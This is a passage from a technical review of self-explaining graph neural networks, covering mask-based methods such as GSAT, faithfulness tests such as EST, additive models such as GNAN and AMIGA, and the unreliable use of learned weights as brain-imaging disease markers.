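Noise is also a bigger problem than the theorem suggests, because a noisy label doesn't fully reveal the pattern, which makes the third term positive. Suppose two patterns are equally common and 11% of the labels are wrong. The pattern carries about 0.5 bits about the label and 1 bit about the graph. With $\beta = 0.8$, selecting it scores $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$, while selecting nothing scores 0. The guarantee can therefore fail for noisy labels such as psychiatric diagnoses.

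### Recovering known patterns

GSAT does well on tasks where the correct explanation is known. In BA-2Motifs, each graph contains either a "house" or a five-node cycle, and the network has to tell which. GSAT ranked the edges of these patterns above the others with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.67 for GNNExplainer and 0.93 for the best post-hoc method that Miao and colleagues tried. On MUTAG, where they took two nitrogen-containing groups as the correct explanation, GSAT reached almost 1.00, compared with 0.62 for the best post-hoc method. GSAT did not lose classification accuracy. On handwritten digits, for example, it classified 96.2% correctly, compared with 95.7% for the same GNN without a mask.

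A harder dataset, Spurious-Motif, tests whether a network can ignore a misleading correlation. Each graph joins a pattern that determines its class (a cycle, house or crane) to a base (a tree, ladder or wheel). In the training data, each class is associated with a particular base, but in the test data the bases are random. Miao and colleagues removed parts of GSAT to see which mattered. When half the training graphs had the base associated with their class, the full version had an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROC fell to 0.66 without the penalty, 0.60 without random dropping, and 0.63 without either. A mask with neither is close to ordinary attention, so most of GSAT's improvement over attention seems to come from how it trains the weights.

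These figures compare the mask with the designers' pattern, which isn't necessarily what the network used. On the same version of Spurious-Motif, GSAT classified only about half the test graphs correctly, while random guessing would get a third right. Evidently, a mask can rank the right edges fairly high even when the classifier is often wrong.

### The average graph and the average prediction

Since $p_e$ is a probability, it is natural to think of GSAT's prediction as an average over the subgraphs that random dropping would produce. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, show that it isn't. They write the average as

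$$F(p; G) = \sum_{G_S \subseteq G} f(G_S) \prod_{e \in G_S} p_e \prod_{e \notin G_S} (1 - p_e)$$

where $f$ is the classifier. Mathematicians call this a multilinear extension. It takes a function defined only for whole edges, each present or absent, and extends it to probabilities. A graph with 20 edges already has about a million subgraphs, so computing the sum exactly is usually impractical. Networks like GSAT instead run the classifier once on a graph whose edges have the weights $p_e$. They compute the prediction for the average graph, not the average of the predictions.

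The two can differ even without activation functions. Suppose a signal travels from node 1 to node 2 in one round of message passing and back to node 1 in the next. It crosses the same edge twice. Let $a$ be 1 if the edge is kept and 0 if it is dropped, each with probability 0.5. The signal is multiplied by $a^2$, and its average is

$$E[a^2] = 0.5 \times 1^2 + 0.5 \times 0^2 = 0.5$$

With an edge weight of 0.5, the signal is instead multiplied by $(E[a])^2 = 0.25$, half as much. The gap is $p - p^2$, which is zero only if $p$ is 0 or 1. At 0.7, the value GSAT pulls unneeded edges towards, it is 0.21. Paths that cross each edge only once don't have this problem, because the average of a product of independent choices is the product of their averages. Chen, Bian and colleagues prove that a linear GNN with more than one layer can't in general match the average over subgraphs.

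Activation functions can cause a gap after a single layer. For example, a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ outputs 1 if two edges are both present and 0 otherwise. If each edge is present independently with probability 0.5, the average output is 0.25. If both edges instead have a weight of 0.5, the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 0$. In Chen, Bian and colleagues' experiments with networks of one to five layers, the gap was smallest with one layer and grew with depth.

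Chen, Bian and colleagues propose two remedies, GMT-lin and GMT-sam. GMT-lin applies the mask in only one round of message passing and uses the original edges in the others, so no signal is multiplied by the same probability twice. GMT-sam samples up to 200 subgraphs for each graph and averages the predictions. After training the extractor this way, they freeze it and train a new classifier that needs only one run per graph. The table compares the results with their rerun of GSAT. The percentages after Spurious-Motif are the share of training graphs that have their class's favourite base.

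| Measure | GSAT | GMT-lin | GMT-sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, BA-2Motifs | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| AUROC, digits | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| AUROC, Spurious-Motif (50%) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| AUROC, Spurious-Motif (90%) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy, Spurious-Motif (50%) | 47.5% | 47.7% | 60.1% |

The sampled version, GMT-sam, clearly produces better masks on the harder tasks, although GMT-lin beats it when the misleading clue is strongest. GMT-sam's final classifier goes back to using weighted edges, and with the ordinary weights its accuracy was only 47.7%, about the same as GSAT's. Accuracy rose to 60.1% when Chen, Bian and colleagues set the lowest weights to exactly zero. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore appeared only once the network removed edges completely, which fits the concern that an edge with a weight of 0.7 still passes most of its message.

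They also measured counterfactual fidelity, which is how far predictions move when random values with the same mean and spread replace the mask. On BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, GSAT's predictions moved two to three times less than those of the sampled version, so its classifier apparently depended less on which edges had high values. GSAT's ranking of the edges can still be useful, and its AUROC on simple tasks is nearly perfect, but its scores don't mean exactly what the word "probability" suggests.

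### Comparison with random subgraphs

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested faithfulness directly. It included GISST, which learns a mask over edges and features and penalises large masks, but not GSAT. *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (2020) introduced GISST and reported explanations that matched or exceeded those of post-hoc methods. The 2023 study's other networks, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, compare a graph with learned prototypes and display the parts that match.

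For each explanation, Christiansen and colleagues also drew a random subgraph of the same size. The table shows how often the prediction changed, with the figure for random subgraphs in brackets. A good explanation has a low number in the third column and a high number in the fourth.

| Network and task | Accuracy | Only the explanation kept | The explanation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GISST, whether a compound enters the brain | 87% | 29% (21%) | 16% (20%) |
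| GISST, house or cycle | 98% | 14% (32%) | 51% (52%) |
| PIGNN+P, whether a compound enters the brain | 86% | 7% (20%) | 33% (22%) |
| PIGNN+P, house or cycle | 100% | 59% (50%) | 1% (50%) |

PIGNN+P classified every house and cycle correctly. Removing the subgraph it gave as an explanation almost never changed its prediction, while removing a random subgraph changed half of its predictions. The explanation evidently missed what the network was using. It wasn't merely redundant with the rest of the graph, because on its own it also failed to preserve the prediction.

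ProtGNN didn't learn two of the four tasks, which leaves 14 combinations of network and task. On average, the explanations were more sufficient than random subgraphs in 11 of the 14, but more necessary in only seven. Many differences were smaller than the variation between training runs, and some test sets were tiny. MUTAG has 188 molecules in this version, so a test set with a tenth of them has about 19. The deletion tests may also have produced graphs unlike the training data. The results still show that a built-in explanation isn't automatically faithful.

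Christiansen and colleagues suggest that prototype networks fail when they translate their explanations. The networks do predict from similarities to prototypes, but a similarity can't be converted exactly into a list of nodes and edges. That account doesn't cover GISST, which applies its mask directly to edges and still did worse than random subgraphs on one of the molecule tasks.

### What the smallest sufficient subgraph leaves out

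Even a mask that works as intended may give little information about a network. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues worked out what GISST, GSAT and the GMT networks are optimised to output. They assume that the classifier labels every graph correctly and that the mask is "hard", meaning its values are all at one of two extremes. The training loss is then lowest exactly when the mask selects what they call a trivial explanation, the smallest subgraph that gives the same prediction on its own.

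Two different classifiers can have the same trivial explanations. For example, one classifier checks whether a graph has any edge, and another checks whether every node has an edge. On a triangle, both output "yes", and any single edge is a trivial explanation for both. A reader who saw only the explanations couldn't tell which rule the network used. A trivial explanation for a "no" can also leave out the node responsible for it. If a graph has three nodes and only two of them are connected, the second classifier outputs "no" because of the third node. But any of the three nodes is a trivial explanation, since a node shown on its own has no edges.

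A stronger kind of explanation, called a prime implicant in logic, must preserve the prediction whichever parts of the original graph are added back, and no smaller part of it may do the same. Suppose the task is to check whether every node has an edge, and the graph is a triangle. A single edge is not a prime implicant, because adding the third node without its edges changes the answer, but two edges are. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that trivial explanations are also prime implicants when the task is to detect whether some pattern is present. Such patterns include the house, the cycle and many chemical groups, which may be why trained masks do so well on these benchmarks. The result doesn't apply to properties of the whole graph. For example, if a diagnosis depended on the average strength of all the connections in a brain, no small subgraph would explain it.

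Prime implicants can be very large and are generally intractable to find, so the paper instead proposes pairing a masked GNN with a simple linear rule based on the sum of all node features. Training determines how much the combined network relies on each. On a task that asks whether a graph has more red or blue nodes, the network relied on the rule. Its accuracy stayed at 99% to 100% without the masked GNN and fell to 50% without the rule. A user could read the correct comparison of colours from the rule's weights, a comparison that no subgraph can express as simply.

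### Masks that encode the answer

A more serious failure is that the extractor can predict the label itself and encode that prediction in the mask, because it processes the whole graph before selecting anything.

In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) give an example that again compares the numbers of red and blue nodes. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both irrelevant to the task. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then highlights the green node if there are at least as many red ones and the violet node if there are more blue ones. The classifier only has to learn to predict "red" when the green node is highlighted and "blue" when the violet node is. The network classifies every graph correctly, but its explanation never includes a red or blue node.

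They prove that this can be an optimal solution under three conditions: the graph fully determines the label, the mask is hard, and each class has one node that appears in every graph. GSAT, GMT-lin and three other designs can then reach the lowest possible expected loss with explanations that contain only these uninformative nodes. The proof extends to subgraphs, so the code doesn't have to consist of single nodes.

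This is consistent with the earlier result on trivial explanations because the assumptions differ. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues assumed a classifier that labels every graph correctly, including the small ones that the mask selects. In a real network, the classifier and the extractor learn together, and training can produce any code between them that gives the right answers.

The code is also consistent with Miao and colleagues' recovery theorem, which proves that selecting the true pattern is a best solution, but not that it is the only one. With two equally common classes and no noise, the true pattern carries one bit about the label and one bit about the graph, so it scores $1 - \beta$. The choice between green and violet carries the same amounts, so it gets the same score. GSAT's actual penalty can even be lower for the code than for the true pattern. With $r = 0.7$ and a mask over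 nodes, the penalty is $5 \times 0.36 = 1.8$ for a pattern of five nodes and 0.36 for a single green node.

Brain graphs allow many such codes. Every scan divided with the same atlas contains the same regions, and in Yang and colleagues' autism network, a region's raw features only identify the region. A masked network trained on similar graphs could highlight the insula for patients and the thalamus for controls, whatever connections it had used to tell them apart. The insula would then look like a clear biomarker, since it would be highlighted in every patient. In another training run, the network might highlight the thalamus for patients and the insula for controls, with no change in accuracy.

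### Tests that miss a code

People who control a network's training can also plant misleading explanations in it with little or no loss of accuracy. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues used networks with planted explanations to check whether faithfulness tests would detect them. The table shows the share of GSAT's explanations that each test rejected. All of these explanations were unfaithful by design, so a perfect test would reject 100%.

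| Test | Red or blue | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | 12% | 65% | 21% | 51% |
| Remove random edges outside it | 11% | 99% | 70% | 14% |
| Replace the rest with part of another graph | 3% | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| EST | 49% | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Two of the existing tests caught nearly every case on the digits. But each test makes only one kind of change, and a code can still work after that change. Removing edges, for instance, reveals nothing about a network that only counts coloured nodes. Keeping only the explanation can also fail. If only the green node remains, the red and blue counts are both zero, and the extractor highlights green again.

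Azzolin, Teso and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) to cover more kinds of change. It keeps the explanation $R$, adds back different parts of the original graph, and records the largest change in the prediction:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big)$$

Here $f$ is the whole network, including the extractor, and $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. If the test adds one blue node to the green one, blue outnumbers red, so the extractor switches to another code and the prediction changes. A prime implicant has to meet the same requirement, except that EST checks a limited number of combinations instead of all of them.

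With 50 combinations per graph, EST still missed about half the false explanations on the colour task. Using more combinations raised the share it caught to about 65%. A random selection of nodes often has the same majority as the full graph, so passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness when the network may be counting something. EST can also reject a faithful explanation if the partial graphs are too unlike the training data. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept that risk because they consider approving a false explanation worse.

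### Codes that arise in ordinary training

The proof shows only that such solutions exist, and training might never find them. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues therefore also trained networks normally, with settings that favoured small explanations. They used GSAT, SMGNN and DIR. SMGNN combines a GISST-style penalty on large masks with an extractor like GSAT's. DIR, which the proof doesn't cover, keeps a fixed share of the graph.

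| Task | Network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the explanations highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | SMGNN | 98.9% | 87% | Green and violet nodes |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2% | The digit |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 65% | Single atoms only weakly related to the class |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0% | The entire sentence |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4% | Emotional words |
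| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 50% | Punctuation and common function words |

The same design can work on one task and fail on another. SMGNN highlighted sensible words in sentences but the background in images of digits, even though it classified most of the digits correctly. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect this failure.

The preference for small explanations probably made these failures more common. DIR normally keeps 60% of a sentence's graph, and Azzolin, Teso and colleagues reduced this to 10%. A mask that can keep only a few nodes may be able to convey the answer only through a code. A researcher who wants a shortlist of ten brain regions out of 200 would impose a similar limit.

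GSAT's result on molecules contrasts with the nearly perfect AUROC that Miao and colleagues reported for MUTAG. The experiments used different settings and measures. AUROC compares the edge ranking with groups that chemists consider relevant, while EST checks whether the selected atoms are enough to determine the prediction.

EST results, including the 0% rejection rate on sentences, need to be read together with the size of the explanation. A mask that selects the entire graph passes automatically because there is nothing left to add back. More generally, EST can't detect irrelevant nodes that a mask includes alongside the relevant ones.

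## Networks whose displayed terms add up to the output

A mask limits which parts of a graph reach the classifier but lets the classifier combine them however it likes. Additive networks do the reverse. They let every input through but combine the inputs only by adding. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) gives the general form:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \cdots + f_D(x_D)$$

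Each $f_d$ is a curve, called a shape function, that training fits to one feature. In a linear model, every curve is a straight line. An additive model can also learn that very low and very high values of a feature both raise the risk, but each feature's contribution still depends only on its own value.

### A curve for each feature and one for distance

Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, extended this form to graphs. Their Graph Neural Additive Network (GNAN) learns a curve $f_k$ for each node feature and a function $\rho$ of distance, and uses a small neural network for each. Instead of passing messages in rounds, it computes one number per node and feature:

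$$h_{ik} = \sum_j \frac{1}{n_i(d_{ij})}\, \rho\Big(\frac{1}{1 + d_{ij}}\Big)\, f_k(x_{jk})$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $n_i(d)$ is the number of nodes at distance $d$ from node $i$. To classify a whole graph, GNAN adds up all these numbers and applies a sigmoid to the total.

Everything before the sigmoid is a sum, so one can collect the terms that come from node $j$:

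$$\text{score} = \sum_j c_j \sum_k f_k(x_{jk}), \qquad c_j = \sum_i \frac{1}{n_i(d_{ij})}\, \rho\Big(\frac{1}{1 + d_{ij}}\Big)$$

The factor $c_j$ depends only on node $j$'s position in the graph, and feature $k$ of that node contributes $c_j f_k(x_{jk})$ to the score. If the feature changes and the edges don't, the score changes by $c_j$ times the change in $f_k$, whatever the other features are, which is the same property that makes linear models easy to interpret.

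For example, take a chain of three nodes, A–B–C, with one feature each. Let $\rho$ be 1 for a node itself, 0.5 for a node one step away and 0.2 for a node two steps away.

| Node | Output of its curve | Position factor $c_j$ | Contribution by source | Sum collected at the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.45 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −2 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1.45 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.9 | 0.9 |

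The last column adds up $h_{ik}$ for each receiving node. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues give both formulas but call the second the node's total contribution, and use it to draw molecules with the more important atoms larger. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, object that this blurs the scores. Node C gets −0.1 although its own feature contributes nothing, because it collects influence from A and B. Both columns add up exactly to the score, so an exact total doesn't determine each node's share. The split by source is better for listing important nodes.

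Removing a node changes the distances and the number of nodes at each distance, so neither column gives the effect of removal. Without C, the score in the example rises from 0.9 to 1.5, even though C's contribution by source is zero.

### Variants that keep part of the split

GNAN needs a separate neural network for every feature. Reddy, Saketh and Chandran reduce this cost in *Interpretable and Parameter Efficient Graph Neural Additive Models with Random Fourier Features* (2025). They build each curve from a fixed set of randomly chosen cosine waves and train only the weight of each wave. With 100 features, this takes about 10,000 parameters instead of 1.7 million. They also replace the distance function with a learned filter that mixes each feature over nearby nodes:

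$$\tilde{X} = \sum_{r=0}^{R} \alpha_r L^r X, \qquad y_i = \sum_k f_k(\tilde{x}_{ik})$$

Here $L$ is a matrix built from the graph's edges, and $\alpha_r$ is the filter's weight on $L^r$, which reaches nodes up to $r$ steps away. The prediction still splits exactly by feature, but not by source node, because the curve acts on a value that already combines several nodes. GNAN's prediction also splits exactly by source node because GNAN applies the curve before mixing nodes.

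Other variants do not give each feature its own network. *Graph Mixing Additive Networks* (2025) lets a group of features share one network, which improves accuracy but makes the individual features harder to interpret. The system in *Ex-GraphRAG* (Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues, 2026) answers biomedical questions by retrieving part of a knowledge graph, which links entities such as drugs and proteins. An additive network condenses the retrieved part, and a language model receives the result along with the same part written out as text. Each node's features form a vector that represents its text. A single coordinate has no meaning on its own, so the system treats the whole vector as one group. The scores show how much each node contributes, but not which of its features were responsible.

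For a question about drugs that act on the gene MAPK1, three of about 200 nodes accounted for roughly 60% of the total importance. But when Kor Sade and colleagues kept only the 25 top-scoring nodes in the text, the share of questions for which the system's first answer was correct fell from 29.3% to 21.2% on the larger retrieved graphs. They think the text had lost "bridge" nodes, such as drug classes, that connect the important ones. This is plausible, but some correct answers may also have been among the dropped nodes, and the researchers didn't compare the result with keeping 25 random nodes.

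The scores divide up only the output of the graph encoder. That output then passes through a nonlinear projection into a language model with 8 billion parameters, which also reads the text directly. A node can therefore account for a tiny share of the encoder's output and still be essential to the answer.

### Attention inside a plain sum

Additive networks can also use attention. In *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) work with hypergraphs, in which one link can join many nodes. To classify a node, they multiply the output of each neighbour's curves by an attention weight $a_{ij}$ and add up the results. Each neighbour's contribution is this product, but they interpret a larger weight alone as a stronger contribution. On a dataset of 3D objects, removing the neighbour with the highest weight lowered the predicted probability 12.2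 times as much as removing a random one, so the weights were a decent guide to importance there.

A second network predicts missing reactions in a cell's metabolism using distance instead of attention. Feng, Zheng and colleagues ranked the other reactions by their full terms. On one dataset, removing all of these reactions lowered the AUROC by 6.3 points. Removing the ten with the largest terms lowered it by 5.0 points, while removing ten random ones lowered it by 0.02. Ranking by exact terms can evidently identify well what a model depends on.

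The largest network of this kind is GITIII-scale, the tumour model whose exact split answered part of Chan and colleagues' objection. It has 2.3 billion parameters. For each cell, it uses the 49 nearest neighbours to predict how far the activity of each of 20,000 genes departs from the average for that cell type. Xiao and colleagues hide the individual states of neighbours of the same type as the cell, because the network could otherwise predict well by copying them.

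For each gene, GITIII-scale's first prediction head (a final set of layers) adds up the neighbours' contributions. Each contribution is an attention weight multiplied by a value, not the weight alone. A neighbour can have different weights for different genes.

The product also differs from the effect of removing a neighbour. In the example below, neighbour 3 contributes −0.3, but removing it would raise the prediction by 0.4 rather than 0.3, because the softmax would redistribute its weight to the other two neighbours, whose weights would become 0.625 and 0.375.

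| Neighbour | Weight | Value | Contribution | Contribution if every value is 2 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.1 | 2.1 |

### Where zero lies

A less obvious problem, shown in the last column, is that the training data don't determine whether a neighbour raises or lowers a gene's activity. Xiao and colleagues train GITIII-scale mainly to make its predictions correlate with the measured values across cells. A small extra term compares the two after standardising both. Neither part of the loss changes if every prediction for a gene is 2 higher. Because the weights sum to 1, adding 2 to every value would raise the predictions by that amount. It would also turn neighbour 3's influence from negative to positive and move neighbour 1 from the smallest contribution to the largest. The data better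 constrain the effect of removing neighbour 3, which is 0.4 whether or not 2 is added.

GNAN has a similar ambiguity. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained it to recognise molecules that cause mutations, using 14 atom types as the features. The entire model fits into one figure, with a curve for distance and one bar per atom type, plus a constant of −5.67. The bars for calcium, sodium and lithium raise the score, while those for nitrogen and phosphorus lower it slightly. But every atom has exactly one type, so adding the same amount to all 14 bars and subtracting it from the constant that each atom carries would leave every prediction unchanged. Only the differences between bars are therefore meaningful, and whether nitrogen appears to lower the score depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

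The heights of the curves are also arbitrary. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that doubling all the feature curves and halving the distance function does not change the output.

Their own network, AMIGA, sets each curve's zero point by subtracting the curve's average over the training data, counting every graph equally regardless of size. A contribution is then a departure from that average. This convention is sensible, but a different one would give different numbers. For example, counting every node equally would give large graphs more influence on the zero point.

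### Combinations that a sum misses

Suppose a gene becomes active only when two types of neighbour are both present. A sum of separate terms for each neighbour can't represent this. The output must be 0 with neither neighbour or only one, so each neighbour's term has to be 0, and the sum is still 0 when both are present. If all four cases are equally common, the closest additive model outputs −0.25 with neither, 0.25 with one and 0.75 with both.

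A classifier can partly get around this by applying a threshold to the sum. With a threshold of 0.5, the same additive model correctly detects "both present". But no additive score can detect "exactly one present" this way, because if each term alone pushes the score over the threshold, the two together push it even higher.

GITIII-scale's second head can represent such combinations because the neighbours exchange information before the network combines them, but its predictions were only slightly more accurate. Their average correlation with the measured values was 0.193, compared with 0.190 for the additive head. Xiao and colleagues conclude that exact decomposition barely reduces accuracy. That seems right for this task, although both correlations are low and the second head may have missed combinations that matter. Their comparisons with other models use the second head's representations,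 so they don't show how well the additive head performs against a GAT.

GNAN also misses some patterns of edges, because it uses edges only to compute the distances between nodes. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues give two graphs of six nodes in which every node has three neighbours and two nodes at distance two. Only one contains triangles, but GNAN always gives both graphs the same score if their nodes have the same features.

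AMIGA adds what GNAN lacks while staying readable. It counts how often each node takes part in small patterns such as triangles, and gives each node three terms: one for its features, one for its patterns and one for the two together. In one molecule, each of three bromine atoms contributed −0.64 because of a single combination of atom type and pattern. Because AMIGA sums these terms over nodes, it still can't represent most effects that depend on the features of two different nodes.

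### Accuracy compared with unrestricted networks

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues reported that GNAN was the best or second-best model on nine of 13 tasks. In the mutation task, it classified 72.2% of molecules correctly, compared with 73.1% for the best of six other networks. Two years later, Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues found much larger gaps. The table compares three additive networks with GIN, an ordinary message-passing GNN. G-NAMRFF is the version with cosine waves. Higher AUROC and lower error are better.

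| Task | GIN | GNAN | G-NAMRFF | AMIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules that cause mutations (AUROC) | 0.868 | 0.751 | 0.698 | 0.828 |
| Compounds that inhibit tumours (AUROC) | 0.868 | 0.651 | 0.734 | 0.768 |
| Proteins that are enzymes (AUROC) | 0.811 | 0.821 | 0.786 | 0.733 |
| Dipole moment of small molecules (error) | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| BA-Reg 1, an artificial task (error) | 108.4 | 372.1 | 441.2 | 4.2 |

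The two studies used different measures and data splits, but that probably doesn't explain the whole discrepancy. In the earlier one, GIN's accuracy on the mutation task was only 69.4%, whereas an AUROC of 0.868 usually goes with an accuracy of nearly 80%. The earlier baselines were probably weak, which made the loss in performance from additivity look smaller than it was. On molecules, that loss seems to be substantial for GNAN and smaller for AMIGA. In *Ex-GraphRAG*, the additive encoder's first answer was correct 28.5% of the time on the smaller retrieved graphs, compared with 29.7% for a GAT. On the larger graphs, it was correct 29.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for GIN.

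An exact explanation can also miss the relevant nodes when the model is inaccurate. On BA-Reg 1, where the relevant nodes are known, GNAN's scores identified them with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.94 for GNNExplainer applied to GIN and 0.99 for AMIGA. GNAN predicted the outcome badly, so its explanation may have been faithful to a model that hadn't found the pattern.

### A linear pathway beside a GAT

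The trade-off may be much smaller for brain scans. *Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared graph networks with simpler models on four large datasets. The tasks were recognising autism, predicting a person's sex and, on two datasets, predicting a fluid intelligence score. Simple methods such as logistic regression did about as well as the best graph networks and better than most of them.

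To find out what message passing added, Han and colleagues varied the share of the strongest edges they kept, starting from none. Ordinary graph networks, including GATs, predicted less accurately as the number of edges increased. Two networks that also carry each region's original features past the message passing were stable, but without that shortcut they declined in the same way.

The likely reason is the choice of node features. Most of these networks describe a region by its correlations with all the others, so each region's features already cover the whole brain and overlap heavily. In the autism data, each region has 200 features, but they vary along only about 26 independent dimensions. Averaging over neighbours makes the regions even more alike. In all four datasets, the networks whose final representations were most similar across regions tended to predict worst.

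Han and colleagues then built a model with two pathways. The linear pathway takes the strength of every connection as a separate input, while the other, a GAT, takes features computed from each region's signal over time, which overlap less. Its AUROC for autism was 0.732, compared with 0.737 for the best other model. On all four tasks, it differed from the best other model by less than the variation between runs. A linear or additive brain classifier may therefore lose little accuracy, at least when its inputs are correlations between regions.

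They display the linear weights and the GAT's average attention side by side, as complementary views of the brain. But only the linear weights, multiplied by the connection strengths, give exact contributions to the linear pathway's output.

### Correlated inputs and shared causes

Even the linear pathway's weights are hard to determine from the data. The largest dataset has 64,620 connections between 360 brain regions but just over 7,000 participants, so many different sets of weights would fit it equally well. Curves have the same problem. If two features nearly always have equal values, a network can add a bump to one curve and subtract it from the other with almost no effect on its predictions. Each version's terms would still add up exactly to its output, but the two versions would give the features different importance. An exact contribution can also belong to a suppressor variable,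 such as a channel that records only the heartbeat.

An exact term also does not show that one thing causes another. Neighbouring cells in a tumour share a blood supply, for instance, so a lack of oxygen could change them all. One cell's state would then help predict another's even if no signal passed between them. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis establishes correlation, and that confirming real effects requires laboratory experiments.

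In one case study, they looked for the signalling pathway most closely related to the growth of blood-vessel cells in a breast tumour. The analysis picked VEGFR2, which existing cancer drugs target. That agreement makes the result plausible, but the estimated signal had a correlation of only 0.23 with the growth marker, so it accounts for about 5% of the marker's variation. For AMIGA, Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest using the terms to form hypotheses and then testing these with controlled changes to the graph.

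## Reading weights as disease markers in brain imaging

Researchers who train a GNN to recognise a psychiatric disorder often want to learn which brain regions or connections distinguish patients from healthy people and might serve as disease markers, as Chan and colleagues explain in their review. They rarely expect doctors to use the GNN for diagnosis. The list of regions is then one of the study's main results. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) discusses brain surgery and the placement of electrodes for deep brain stimulation as possible uses of such results, so a wrong list could eventually harm patients.

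### What 65 studies reported

Chan and colleagues searched two databases in October 2024. They found 65 studies that applied GNNs to resting-state scans (functional MRI of people who aren't doing a task) and named possible markers of ADHD, autism, depression or schizophrenia. The classifiers' accuracy averaged about 76%. The studies chose their markers in many ways, including attention weights, pooling scores, trained masks, gradients and GNNExplainer. Of the 42 studies of autism, 14 used attention or pooling. Most studies reported the top few features and cited earlier work with similar findings. Only six of the 65 used an objective metric to check how robust their markers were.

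The markers agreed poorly between studies. In autism, five areas each appeared in more than three studies: the precuneus, superior temporal gyrus, thalamus, prefrontal cortex and cingulate cortex. Chan and colleagues found no connection that matched exactly between studies.

Part of the contrast between regions and connections arises because there are far more connections to choose from. An atlas of 116 regions has 6,670 possible connections. If two studies each picked five items at random, they would have about a 20% chance of sharing at least one region but only a 0.4% chance of sharing at least one connection.

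For the same reason, the recurring regions are weaker evidence than they seem. About 25 of the autism studies named regions. If each had picked five out of 116 at random, two or three regions would have appeared in at least four studies. The precuneus appears in seven, which is unlikely to be chance. But all seven used scans from the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE), as did 37 of the 42 autism studies, so they don't confirm the result independently. Chan and colleagues note that most studies don't account for age and sex. If the patients and controls in ABIDE differ in age, for example, many networks could pick up the same irrelevant region.

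### Other reasons for the disagreement

Two thirds of the autism studies found their markers by means other than learned weights, so learned weights alone can't explain the disagreement. The studies also used different atlases, patients and models. Chan and colleagues cite research in which markers from pooled datasets were biased towards the largest hospital or university that contributed scans, and in which correcting for differences between scanners changed the markers. Some studies list their top 30 features and others mention only a few. Patients with the same diagnosis can also differ biologically, so two different lists could both be correct.

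Even a small technical choice can change how brain regions rank. In *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026) analysed scans of 871 people, 403 of them with autism. They trained two support vector machines on the same tables of correlations between regions, changing only the formula for how much two people's tables differ. The AUROC was almost the same, at 0.709 and 0.718, but typically only one or two of the five people most similar to each person were the same under both formulas. When they ranked regions by how much altering each one changed the classifier's score, the two rankings matched only in part. Support vector machines have no learned attention or pooling weights, so such weights can't have caused the difference.

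The choice of explanation method still seems to matter. The review includes two analyses of the same 184 people, some with schizophrenia, that used the same atlas but different explanation methods, and they found no connections in common. A group that applied one model and one explanation method to two depression datasets, however, found several connections in both. These results suggest that explanation methods account for some of the disagreement between studies, but the review can't show how much. There are only two cases, and the schizophrenia analyses also used different models.

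### Markers from recent networks

Studies published since the review still present learned weights as markers, often with few checks. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a review of dementia research, found only one study that had tested its explanations with a formal measure of correctness.

In *D-GATNet*, Ain, Temizel and Jawed (2026) trained a graph attention network on 194 people from one site, 78 of them with ADHD, and reported a balanced accuracy of 85%. They used the attention weights to propose markers in the cerebellum, precuneus and frontal lobe, and checked the weights only by noting that earlier research had linked these areas to ADHD. For each part of the data, they trained five copies of the network from different random seeds and combined the predicted diagnoses by vote. Accuracy was only 77% without the vote, so the copies' predictions must have differed for many people.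 Comparing the copies' attention weights would have shown whether the highlighted regions also differed, but Ain and colleagues used the seeds only to improve the predictions.

*A Multi-Atlas Dynamic Connectivity Transformer Fused with 4D Spatiotemporal Modeling* (2026) scores brain regions in an autism classifier by multiplying the total attention each region receives by the length of its final representation, then averaging over correctly classified autistic people. The score partly accounts for the representation's size but not its sign, so it can't show whether a region counted for or against a diagnosis of autism. The average also leaves out the controls, so a region that scores highly in everybody would appear to be a marker of autism.

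### Matching earlier studies

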